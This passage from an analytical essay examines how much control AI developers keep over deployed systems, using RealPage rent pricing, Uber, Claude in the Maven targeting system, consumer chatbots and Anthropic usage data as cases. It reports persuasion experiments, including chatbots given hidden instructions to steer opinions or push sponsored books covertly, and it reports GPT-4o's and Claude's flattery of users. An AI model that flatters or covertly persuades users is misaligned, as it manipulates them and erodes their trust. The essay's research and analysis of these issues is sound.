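3. If the building was ahead of or behind the forecast, or if competitors' rents had moved, it recommended a change.
4. It estimated how demand would respond to different rents and used this to determine the size of the change.

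The software would never recommend a rent below the bottom of the market range, but it could go above the top. If comparable apartments cost between $1,800 and $2,200, for example, it might recommend $2,250 but not $1,750, no matter how many apartments were empty.

Each morning, one of the landlord's property managers accepted the recommendation, kept the previous day's rent or entered a different one. The system was therefore assistive, but the government alleged that RealPage had deliberately made it inconvenient to refuse recommendations. A manager could accept all of them at once but had to justify each rejection in writing, and preferring another price was not a sufficient reason. A RealPage adviser usually read the justification and could take a disagreement to the manager's boss.

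Landlords could also let the software approve its own recommendations within limits, which RealPage set by default at a change of 3% a day and 8% a week. RealPage taught its advisers to persuade reluctant clients to turn this feature on with a limit of 0%. At that limit the software would approve nothing, but the adviser would later only have to persuade the client to raise it.

### How far the managers followed

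RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final rent was within 1% of it. By that measure, landlords accepted 40–50% of recommendations for new leases from January 2017 to June 2023. Nearly 60% of final rents were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%. In a private lawsuit, Saveri Law Firm's *Complaint* (2023) alleged that landlords adopted RealPage's prices 80–90% of the time. Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of adopting a price.

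The acceptance rate can understate the software's influence. Suppose a manager would have charged $1,900, sees a recommendation of $2,000 and settles on $1,970. RealPage would count this as a rejection, although the recommendation raised the rent by $70. Even after a manager rejected a recommendation, the software still converted the manager's figure into prices for individual apartments and lease lengths. With a setting that RealPage strongly recommended, it used competitors' future vacancies to do so.

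The wider measure can overstate the software's influence. Rents usually change little from day to day, so a manager who ignored the software and kept yesterday's rent could often have been within 5% of its recommendation. Managers also watched competitors before they had such software. The percentages therefore show that rents stayed close to the recommendations, but not how much lower rents would have been without the recommendations.

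### What the settlement changed

The government alleged that RealPage and the landlords had illegally agreed to share confidential information and align their rents, and that RealPage had illegally monopolised the market for the software. RealPage denies wrongdoing. In November 2025 it reached a proposed settlement with the Justice Department that required neither damages nor an admission of guilt, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

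The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the terms, which RealPage agreed to follow while the court considered them.

| Feature | Alleged practice | Proposed settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors' confidential data in nightly recommendations | Used in nearly every step | Prohibited, with narrow exceptions |
| Confidential data for training models | Recent data from competing landlords | At least 12 months old and not from active leases |
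| Rejecting a recommendation | Written justification and possible escalation | RealPage may not obstruct it or reward acceptance |
| Automatic approval | RealPage supplies default limits | Each landlord sets its own limits |
| Limits on recommended rents | Firm minimum, flexible maximum | Equally flexible in both directions |

The settlement would last seven years, although the government could end it after four. An outside monitor would check compliance for three years. Lee Hepner, an antitrust lawyer, called the settlement a "sham" in Common Dreams and argued that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing.

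The new terms address two of the conditions for real authority. Managers can refuse more easily, and landlords decide how much the software may approve without them. But thousands of managers can still get their recommendations from one company's method. Suppose RealPage made a change that raised every recommendation by 1%, and managers passed on half of the increase. The rent on a $2,000 apartment would rise by $10 a month, which no manager would have much reason to question. Once all 3 million apartments had new leases, tenants would be paying $30 million more a month.

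A later settlement with one of the landlords, Willow Bridge, goes further. The company manages more than 240,000 apartments and used RealPage's recommendations every day. Under the terms in the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), it may not use outside pricing software whose algorithm was trained on other landlords' data. It may use its own software only if it keeps the data of different property owners separate. These rules limit how much one set of data can influence competing landlords, regardless of who approves the rents.

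In May 2026, after eight public comments, the government reaffirmed its support for the RealPage settlement (Department of Justice, *United States et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al*, 2026). Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states wants to pursue its own case. Renters who sued RealPage and about 50 large property companies obtained settlements worth nearly $360 million, which a federal court approved in October (Strupp, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, 2026). The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing.

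### Who sets the fare

Property managers could at least enter a different rent. Ride-hailing drivers usually cannot change the fare, although *The Turing Transformation* presents their work as a success for augmentation. Their apps combine navigation software, which suggests a route the driver can ignore, with dispatch software, which determines who is offered a trip and on what terms.

The UK Supreme Court examined those terms in *Uber BV v Aslam* (2021), when it ruled that the drivers who had sued Uber were workers with rights to the minimum wage and paid leave. Uber set the fares, and drivers could charge less, at their own expense, but not more. Drivers could decline trips, but Uber did not tell them the destination until they had picked up the passenger. It also monitored how often drivers declined trips and logged out those who declined too many.

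The court was describing the app as it worked in 2016. In many places, Uber has since begun to show drivers the destination and their pay before they accept a trip, which makes their right to refuse more useful. It has also withdrawn some of their choices. In 2020 it let drivers in California ask for multiples of its standard fare, but it ended this option in 2021.

Taxi drivers often don't set their fares either. In London, a public authority sets the maximum fares for black cabs. Ride-hailing therefore moved this decision mainly from public authorities to private companies, which can change prices from minute to minute.

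Uber built its dispatch system and runs the business that depends on it, so it is both developer and deployer, like Waymo. It has similar control over prices and the allocation of trips, even though its cars have human drivers. This control comes from its two roles rather than from helping people drive, since a phone map also helps drivers navigate but doesn't set fares.

### Claude and the Maven system

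The US military's Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to help officers find and select targets. Palantir began offering Anthropic's Claude to defence and intelligence agencies in late 2024, using Amazon's cloud. The Defense Department is the deployer, and Palantir and Anthropic are both developers.

The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that Maven, with Claude's help, had suggested hundreds of targets for the war against Iran, provided their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is an average of one every 86 seconds. The average does not show how long anyone considered a particular target, because many officers presumably worked at the same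 time and some planning took place before the war.

Anthropic and the Defense Department were already disputing what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic wanted to keep its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on being able to use the model for any lawful purpose. On 27 February, the day before the war began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month transition for the military. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors.

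Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation that the Defense Department had made under a separate law. Those rulings left Anthropic excluded from the department's contracts while the litigation continued, although it could still work with other agencies.

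The government argued in court that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of Anthropic's public-sector business, replied that the company had no way to do this. He said it could not see what military users typed, had no remote off switch and could not install an update without approval from the government and the cloud provider. If he is right, Anthropic had much less control over Claude in this setting than in its ordinary service. It had determined the model's default behaviour through training and could negotiate over permitted uses, but it could not check whether the military kept to those uses.

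One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek reported that US officials blamed outdated intelligence, excessive reliance on AI and warnings that had been ignored. It also reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

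Anthropic's restriction on fully autonomous weapons depends on a human taking the final step. An officer with current intelligence and enough time can reject a target that the system ranks highly, but one who sees only an old image and a list of coordinates may approve it. That strike would still not count as fully autonomous, and Anthropic cannot tell from outside the military's network which kind of review the target received.

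## General-purpose assistants and their influence on users' decisions

ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini are general-purpose assistants, hosted services that answer questions on almost any subject, and more than a billion people use them. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether to repair a washing machine can freely ignore the answer, unlike an officer reviewing targets, who works under orders and time pressure. Users usually take the final step themselves, so formally, the assistants' developers don't make the decisions.

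### Advisers and agents

In the op-ed *Two Models for Agentic AI*, Acemoglu (2025) contrasts AI advisers, which make recommendations tailored to each person, with autonomous agents, which act on a person's behalf. He argues that advisers leave people "in the driver's seat", while agents would automate more jobs and deprive people of the learning and sense of purpose that come from making their own choices.

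His most original argument is about bargaining. Suppose a part costs its seller 60 to make and is worth 100 to a buyer. Any price in between benefits both, and people usually settle near the middle because they care about their reputations and few dare to hold out. Neither restraint applies to a buyer's agent trained never to pay more than 61, and a seller without other customers may have to accept that price. If the seller's agent refuses to go below 99, there is no sale and the two companies lose a joint gain of 40. An adviser might recommend the same limits, but a person would decide whether to follow them.

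This safeguard works only if people sometimes reject the advice. If one assistant told every buyer to offer 61 and nearly all of them did, sellers would be little better off than if they dealt with agents. Acemoglu focuses on users and the people they deal with, and does not discuss how much influence the adviser's developer has.

The knowledge-collapse model that Acemoglu and colleagues later built also complicates the case for advisers, because it implies that advice can harm people by being too accurate. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that the implied remedy, deliberately imprecise AI, is mostly unrealistic politically and commercially. It also points out that nobody measured how sharply people would cut their effort.

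OpenAI's leaders say they want to help people rather than replace them. Altman's May 2026 promise to "augment and elevate people", which Tadepalli quotes, also ruled out "entities to replace them". Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI* reports that he called "jobs doomerism" probably wrong in the long term. A month later, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that "entirely automating everything" would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people would continue to decide what is worth doing. But their plan includes an automated AI researcher, and they expect AI systems working with OpenAI's staff to do a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028.

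They also want to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system as capable as a person at most work). They say they do not want power to end up with a few companies. The two aims are compatible if supplying advice gives a company little power, or if people can easily get advice elsewhere.

### One per cent of 100 million

Suppose 100 million people a year ask an assistant whether to repair a broken washing machine or replace it, and 40% of them choose repair. The developer then changes a default so that the assistant discusses repair first and estimates its cost. If this leads 1% of users to choose repair instead of replacement, repairs rise from 40 million to 41 million, even though every user was free to disagree and 99% did what they would have done anyway.

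That 1% depends on how often the advice changes and how often people follow it. The new default might change the advice in 5% of consultations and persuade a fifth of those users. A system that ordered repairs and replacements by itself would have altered all 5 million decisions. Supporters of the claim about automation have this difference in mind, though greater reach can offset it.

The effect would be hard to detect from outside. A researcher comparing people with and without the new default would need about 38,000 in each group for a good chance of detecting a one-point difference. The developer could easily measure the effect by giving the new default to some of its users first. A change in the advice itself is easier to detect, because anyone can ask an assistant the same question every week and compare the answers.

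### Recommending, framing and declining

A developer can influence what an assistant recommends when the user has not said exactly what they want. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Taylor, a Democratic voter who consulted Claude before the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Her goal was to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt, and she asked for strategic voting options. Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a city council member.

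An assistant can also frame a question without recommending anything. An answer about a job offer that starts with the salary may lead to a different decision from one that starts with the commute. Framing matters in writing too. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which draws on logs from 1,291 writing sessions, describes how people using an opinionated writing assistant shift from producing their own ideas to evaluating the assistant's. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write about politics with and without AI. Readers who did not know which texts involved AI judged writers to be more opinionated and more competent when the writers had used AI. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted versions.

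Finally, developers influence what an assistant declines to discuss. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, instructed several models to argue for or against conspiracy theories in conversations with 3,996 Americans. The models could raise belief in the theories as well as lower it, but GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. That refusal protected users, but a developer could also make an assistant avoid a legitimate subject, such as how to organise a union. Users who see a refusal can look elsewhere, but they have no reason to do so if the assistant leaves an option out of a list without saying so.

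### Experiments on opinions

Assistants can change people's opinions when instructed to. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, in which 76,977 British adults each discussed political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. A conversation with a model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to almost 11. A month later, 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

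These participants had agreed to a political discussion, which few people seek from an assistant. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to what a developer could do in secret. They built a chatbot, which 3,160 registered voters from three American states used for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants' chatbots had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.

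The chatbot's hidden campaign on basic income shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted other participants' opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, roughly ten times as much. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of the conversations, and 40% of the participants it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject. Even those who did changed their minds very little. Participants rated the secretly persuasive chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

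An earlier test on the same platform suggests that a default has more influence when users are already discussing the subject. Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk about social media with a chatbot that either presented it favourably or gave a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and the difference was still 0.10 three weeks later. This test is probably a better guide to the washing machine example, where users ask about the decision they have to make.

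### Experiments on purchases and votes

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot. They had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a reader choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Afterwards, they asked participants whether anything had seemed biased and which books the system had promoted. A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

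| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Listing sponsored books first in the chat made no significant difference compared with the search page, but active persuasion nearly tripled the share of people who chose one. Labels barely reduced the effect. Participants could exchange their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded were no more likely to do so than the others. When they learned about the sponsorship, about 5 percentage points fewer kept the book. The experiment involved a single choice of a free book, so people may be harder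 to steer when spending their own money on something expensive.

Experiments with real money have produced mixed results. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), which had 572 participants including advisers, people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed it with ChatGPT, some with a participant acting as an adviser and some with nobody. The people deciding preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. One likely reason is that the first system was trying to raise money, while the second was only supposed to help people decide.

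None of these experiments measured votes in an election, but Velez and colleagues converted their results into support for a hypothetical ballot proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month. The open conversation shifted support by 21 percentage points and the hidden campaign by 1 point, which could easily have been chance. But the effect in the washing machine example is also 1 point, and Velez and colleagues acknowledge that small effects can matter in a close election.

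Few people seem to ask assistants how to vote. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about politics and that 3% of these ended in advice or a recommendation, which is about 15,000 in every 100 million conversations. The share may rise as more people get used to asking. Shortly before the midterm elections, McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting facts about voting wrong.

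### Disempowerment in real conversations

Experiments show what assistants can do when instructed to persuade. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use in *Who's in Charge?*, analysing 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The paper defines people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

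One of their examples is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure them into ranking the economy above nature when they do not really hold that view. It might also draft a public comment that misstates their position. Changing someone's mind or giving advice they follow is not disempowering in itself.

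A transcript seldom shows a person's deeper values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They used Claude models to rate this potential in each conversation from none to severe. Severe potential for false beliefs, as when Claude confirmed a user's delusion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day if there were 100 million daily conversations. Severe potential for distorted values or actions was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

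Evidence of actual harm was less common. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent a Claude-drafted message to a partner or relative and immediately regretted it.

These may be underestimates, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so. But the researchers saw each conversation in isolation and could not tell what users would have believed or done without Claude. Someone already convinced of a conspiracy might have found encouragement elsewhere. The automatic ratings also contained errors, and other companies' assistants may behave differently.

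Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by agreeing too readily with what they already thought. This flattery can make people worse at judging their own situation, but it does not push them all in the same direction. It reduces users' control over their decisions without producing a particular outcome for Anthropic.

Developers can still have a commercial reason to tolerate disempowerment. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer that trained its models to earn such ratings could unintentionally make disempowerment worse.

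### GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Trials with a small number of users had gone well, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had not intended the flattery, but its update changed the advice that hundreds of millions of people received, and the company was able to reverse the change within days.

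Routine updates can also change how persuasive a model is. The 2025 persuasion experiments included two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, that differed only in the later stages of their training. Given the same instructions to persuade, the newer version moved opinions 3.5 points more. Most users would have no way of knowing about such a difference.

OpenAI later withdrew GPT-4o altogether. It first removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to the older model, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. In January 2026 the company gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but given the size of ChatGPT's audience, this was probably hundreds of thousands of people. The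 protests delayed the retirement by six months, but users could not prevent it because they had no copy of the model to run themselves.

### What users can do

People who use assistants have several defences that applicants to an automated lender lack. They can ignore the advice, as participants in the malaria experiment effectively did. They can ask the assistant to argue the opposite case, or set standing instructions that override most of the defaults in OpenAI's Model Spec. They can also consult a competitor's assistant, though a flaw that all assistants share would be harder to spot this way. The five models in the book experiment came from five companies and were about equally persuasive, but a company that promoted its own sponsors would probably recommend different books from its rivals.

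Users' suspicion of an assistant also gives them some protection from its influence. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased. Velez and colleagues therefore think that a company that steered its users would risk losing their trust and their business. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI has not been as persuasive in the real world as in experiments.

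Assistants can also give people more control over their decisions. Without the assistant, the owner of the washing machine might not have known that a repair was possible, and would have asked a shop that profits from selling new machines. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) suggests that AI agents could identify gaps in people's knowledge and show them material they would not have sought out. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. If a million people choose repair because the assistant gave them accurate prices, they have arguably gained control even though a developer's default affected the outcome, but this argument is weaker if the prices are wrong.

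Influence that nobody intends or directs is also weaker than control. OpenAI did not choose what GPT-4o's flattery would lead people to do, and the results probably varied as much as the users' plans did. But a developer that knows about such an effect and can remove it has some control over whether it continues.

Even deliberate steering through an assistant is imprecise. In the washing machine example, the developer could change about ten of the next thousand decisions but not choose which ten. If the system ordered repairs and replacements by itself, its developer could change as many of the thousand as it liked. An assistant's developer would also lose its influence if users moved to a competitor.

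## Which features of a deployment predict developer control

Whether a system replaces a worker does not always predict how much control its developer has. A consumer chatbot replaces nobody, but its developer can change overnight the advice that millions of people get. A welding robot replaces a welder, but the welds it makes are usually not something its manufacturer can change. Scoring a wider range of deployments shows whether these two cases are exceptions.

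### Ten deployments compared

A deployment counts as automated here if no person takes the final step. The developer gets one point for each of five powers it can use without the deployer's agreement: setting defaults, changing them by update, limiting uses, withdrawing access and observing use. Each power counts equally, regardless of its strength.

| Deployment (developer) | Type | Does the developer or its partner run it? | Score | Powers the developer lacks |
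|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi (Waymo) | Automated | Yes | 5 | None |
| Refund agent (maker of the hosted model) | Automated | Yes | 5 | None, unless a contract keeps data private |
| Shopping agent (Perplexity) | Automated | Yes | 5 | None |
| Invoice sorter (Alibaba) | Automated | No | 1 | All except setting defaults |
| Factory robot (manufacturer) | Automated | No | 1 | All except setting defaults |
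| Rent recommendations (RealPage, before its settlement) | Assistive | Yes | 5 | None |
| Ride-hailing (Uber) | Assistive | Yes | 5 | None |
| Call-centre assistant (outside AI firm) | Assistive | Yes | 5 | None |
| Claude in Maven (Anthropic) | Assistive | Yes, on Amazon's cloud | 2 | Updating, withdrawing access, observing |
| Consumer chatbot (OpenAI) | Assistive | Yes | 5 | None |

The call-centre score assumes that the AI firm ran the assistant itself, and the Maven score relies on what Anthropic told the court.

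Predicting a score of 4 or 5 for every automated system and a lower score for every assistive one is right in four of the ten cases: the robotaxi, the refund agent, the shopping agent and Maven. Predicting a high score for every system is right in seven, so in these cases using automation as the predictor is less accurate than ignoring the differences between systems. Predicting a high score only where the developer or its partner runs the system is right in nine, with Maven the only miss.

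Several labels are open to dispute. If the shopping agent requires approval before it pays, it is assistive, and automation's count drops to three. If Uber's system counts as automated because no driver sets the fare, the count rises to five, and it reaches six if landlords also let RealPage's recommendations take effect automatically. If Maven counts as run by the government, because the government had to approve every update, hosting's count rises to ten out of ten.

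The ten cases are illustrations, not a sample, so the counts depend on which cases are chosen. Replacing the chatbot, the call-centre assistant and the rent software with assistants that run on their users' own machines would raise automation's count from four to seven, while hosting's would stay at nine. Comparing systems that run in the same way is more informative. Among the eight that a developer or its partner runs, all three automated systems score 5, as do four of the five assistive ones. Both local systems are automated and score 1, and a local assistant would score about the same.

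The comparison is biased toward hosting, because whoever runs the servers can almost always update the model, cut off a customer and see the traffic. Three of the five points therefore nearly follow from the definition of hosting. The scores also measure power over a system and leave out power over the resulting decisions, which supporters of the claim care about most. A developer with all five powers over a system that only gives advice still depends on people taking that advice.

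### What Anthropic's usage figures can test

Anthropic's Economic Index covers far more cases, but all of them involve Anthropic's own models. For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai, its chat service, and from the programming interface businesses use to build Claude into their own software. The index sorts the conversations into five types and groups those types into automation and augmentation.

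Two of the types count as automation. In a directive exchange, the user hands over a whole task, such as translating a document, and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a feedback loop, the user asks for something, such as an edited email, and then sends it back with a correction. In augmentation, the user works through a task with Claude, asks it to explain something or gets its feedback.

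These types describe a conversation, not what happens afterwards. A translator who asks for a draft, checks it and sends it to the client has taken the final step, but the index would record automation. The classification of feedback loops is especially debatable. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) counted them as augmentation in its analysis of 3,364 task-level patterns from the index and found 78.7% augmentation. Counting them as automation, as Anthropic does, would cut that figure to 46.2%.

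The labels still provide some information about work. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) estimates which activities are exposed to technology that replaces labour. It found that Anthropic's automated share tended to be higher for activities exposed only to replacement, though it treats this as secondary evidence.

According to the January 2026 edition of the *Anthropic Economic Index report*, augmentation made up 56% of conversations in the chat service in January 2025, 47% that August and 52% that November. PPC Land reported that it was 53% in February 2026. Business use through the programming interface has been much more automated. Anthropic put the automated share of business use at 77% in August 2025, compared with 49% in chat. The business share had fallen sharply by February 2026, although Anthropic still described these workflows as far more likely to be directive. One possible reason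 for the fall is that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had come to account for a large part of the traffic. It splits a job into many small requests, which the index labels as separate tasks.

Anthropic hosts Claude in both settings and has much the same five powers in each, even though the automated share differs by 28 percentage points. Coding work shows the same pattern over time. Between August 2025 and February 2026, computing and mathematical tasks grew by 14% as a share of business traffic and shrank by 18% as a share of chat, as programmers moved from conversations to more automated workflows. These programmers were less involved in the individual steps, but Anthropic still ran the model.

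The index's June edition comes closer to holding everything else constant. Anthropic (2026) rated on a five-point scale how much Claude decided for itself, and found that Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than ordinary conversations. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more when doing the same kinds of task. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session took a single prompt. Among sessions that used Sonnet, one class of Claude models, the gap was still 0.26 points. So people delegated different amounts depending on the product, even with the same developer and class of model. Since Anthropic designed both products, a developer's choices may also affect how much people automate.

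Business customers can also control more of the system than chat users can. Like the online shop with its refund agent, a company that uses the programming interface sets the instructions and permissions and can often delay a change of model. Businesses that use Claude for complex tasks also tend to send it long inputs, so more of the answer depends on information they chose. Somebody typing into Claude.ai can add standing instructions, but can't enforce a spending limit through separate payment software. Anthropic's figures show more automation through the programming interface than in chat, so the deployer has more control in the more automated channel, which is the opposite of what the claim implies.

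The business has that advantage, but not everyone affected by its decisions does. If the agent refuses a customer a refund, the customer cannot change the shop's instructions or Anthropic's training.

The index cannot compare hosted systems with local ones, because Anthropic does not see models that run elsewhere. Its business figures also exclude customers who reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. The index covers only one company's customers, and firms that care most about independence may have chosen an open-weight model instead.

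### Where the model runs and who can modify it

Location predicts control well because it usually determines who has access to the running system, but there are exceptions. Claude ran on Amazon's cloud in the Maven system, yet Anthropic said it could not update the model there without approval. Conversely, a manufacturer could change a factory robot's behaviour from another continent if the robot installed the manufacturer's updates automatically.

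The developer's ability to modify the running system without the deployer's approval is therefore a more exact predictor, and it fits all ten cases in the table. This is partly circular because changing a system by update is one of the five powers scored. Without that power, however, the same seven systems would still score highest and the same three lowest.

However, companies can share the power to modify a system. The online shop can rewrite its refund agent's instructions this afternoon, and the model's developer can retrain the model next month, so both have some control over how the agent handles complaints.

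### Replacement, contracts and responsibility

How easily a deployer can replace a system is a poor predictor of the developer's score. A chatbot's developer has all five powers, even though users can switch to a competitor in minutes. Changing to another make of robot might require a factory to rebuild part of its production line, but the robot's manufacturer has only one of the powers. Ease of replacement has more effect on how freely a developer uses its powers, but only for changes that customers notice.

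Replacement becomes more complicated when one AI system chooses among others. In *Going Headless?*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) consider companies that make specialised AI products for fields such as accounting and law, and that now let general-purpose agents call on those products. The company that runs the agent doesn't need a contract with the specialist to build its own substitute, change which outside tools the agent tries first, or learn from the requests that pass through. Open technical standards make it easier to connect a tool to many agents, but they don't limit these choices. OpenAI, for instance, featured a plugin from the software company Wolfram in ChatGPT and later discontinued all plugins.

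Hydari and Muzaffar focus mainly on who earns the profits, but running the interface also gives a company some control over decisions. When a user asks an agent for help with a tax return, the order in which the agent tries outside tools can affect what goes on the form. The company that runs the agent has this influence whether the agent files the return itself or drafts it for the user to sign, and it doesn't need to own the specialist's model.

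Contracts can take away powers that a developer would otherwise have from hosting a system. Hydari and Muzaffar report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer business terms that by default exclude customers' data from training. The Defense Department had a say over updates to Claude, while a small shop probably has to accept standard terms. A contract is a good predictor of developer control where the customer has enough leverage to negotiate it and can tell whether the developer is keeping to it. Compliance is hard to check for data, because a developer has to observe some use to keep a service running, and outsiders cannot easily establish whether it also learns from what it observes.

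Legal responsibility predicts who will want control better than it predicts who has it. An accountant who signs an audit may lose her licence if it is wrong, so she has reason to check the software's conclusions and keep records of how it reached them. Hydari and Muzaffar advise specialist firms to keep this kind of work, including professional sign-off and evidence for regulators, even if they give up the interface. They also warn of "rule debt", the burden of governing and maintaining business rules after a customer moves them from well-governed systems into an agent's instructions, as the shop might do with its €50 refund limit.

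But a party with little control can still be responsible, as the German bank was. When the European judges treated SCHUFA's score itself as a decision, they moved legal responsibility closer to SCHUFA, which already had the influence, without increasing the bank's influence.

### What automation adds

None of these features reflects whether a person can still refuse. Suppose an update would change 100 of a system's next 1,000 recommendations, and reviewers, if there are any, would let 60 of those changes through.

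| | Developer can update the system | Developer cannot update it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | 100 decisions change | 0 |
| Assistive | 60 decisions change | 0 |

Automation adds 40 changed decisions in the first column and none in the second. Its effect depends on what the developer could already do, which economists call an interaction. The effect is larger where people are more independent. In the washing machine example, it would have been fivefold. If a reviewer approves everything without reading it, automation adds no changed decisions, even in a hosted system.

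The same reasoning roughly indicates what the gap in Anthropic's figures might mean. Suppose people stop half of the changes in augmented exchanges and none in automated ones. Using the August 2025 shares and excluding exchanges that fit neither label, about 93% of changes would take effect in business traffic and 76% in chat. This assumption favors the claim, since many people check work that the index counts as automated. Even so, the difference is smaller than the automated shares of 77% and 49% might suggest.

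Automation also allows a system to make more decisions than people could review. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even for non-technical employees, reading everything their agents produced would have taken half the working week. Employees have responded partly by building tools to monitor the agents. The figures show how people can keep the right to refuse a system's decisions but lack the time to use it. They don't show control passing from one company to another, because Anthropic is both developer and deployer here.

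The more decisions a system makes, the more of them a change can affect before anyone reacts. If a lender's staff process 40 applications a day and an automated system processes 4,000, a mistake that takes three days to discover affects up to 120 applicants with staff and up to 12,000 with the automated system. This applies whether the mistake is a developer's faulty update or the lender's own badly chosen threshold.

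Whether companies have lost the staff who could take over from an AI system is harder to establish. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews about 58 companies that use Claude, found few layoffs but reduced hiring. Most of these companies can presumably still find an experienced employee to take over if a system fails. They would have more trouble later, when those employees retire and the companies have trained fewer people to replace them.

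Firms that automate also have reasons to keep some expertise. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which AI makes mistakes that only a knowledgeable person can recognise. A firm that automates its junior workers' tasks therefore hires fewer but more skilled juniors, who can check the output. A firm that uses AI to augment its juniors can hire less knowledgeable people, because the tool supplies the knowledge they lack. If the developer then withdrew the tool, the augmenting firm might cope less well than the automating firm, even with more employees. The result depends on firms checking the output, which they might stop doing as models improve.

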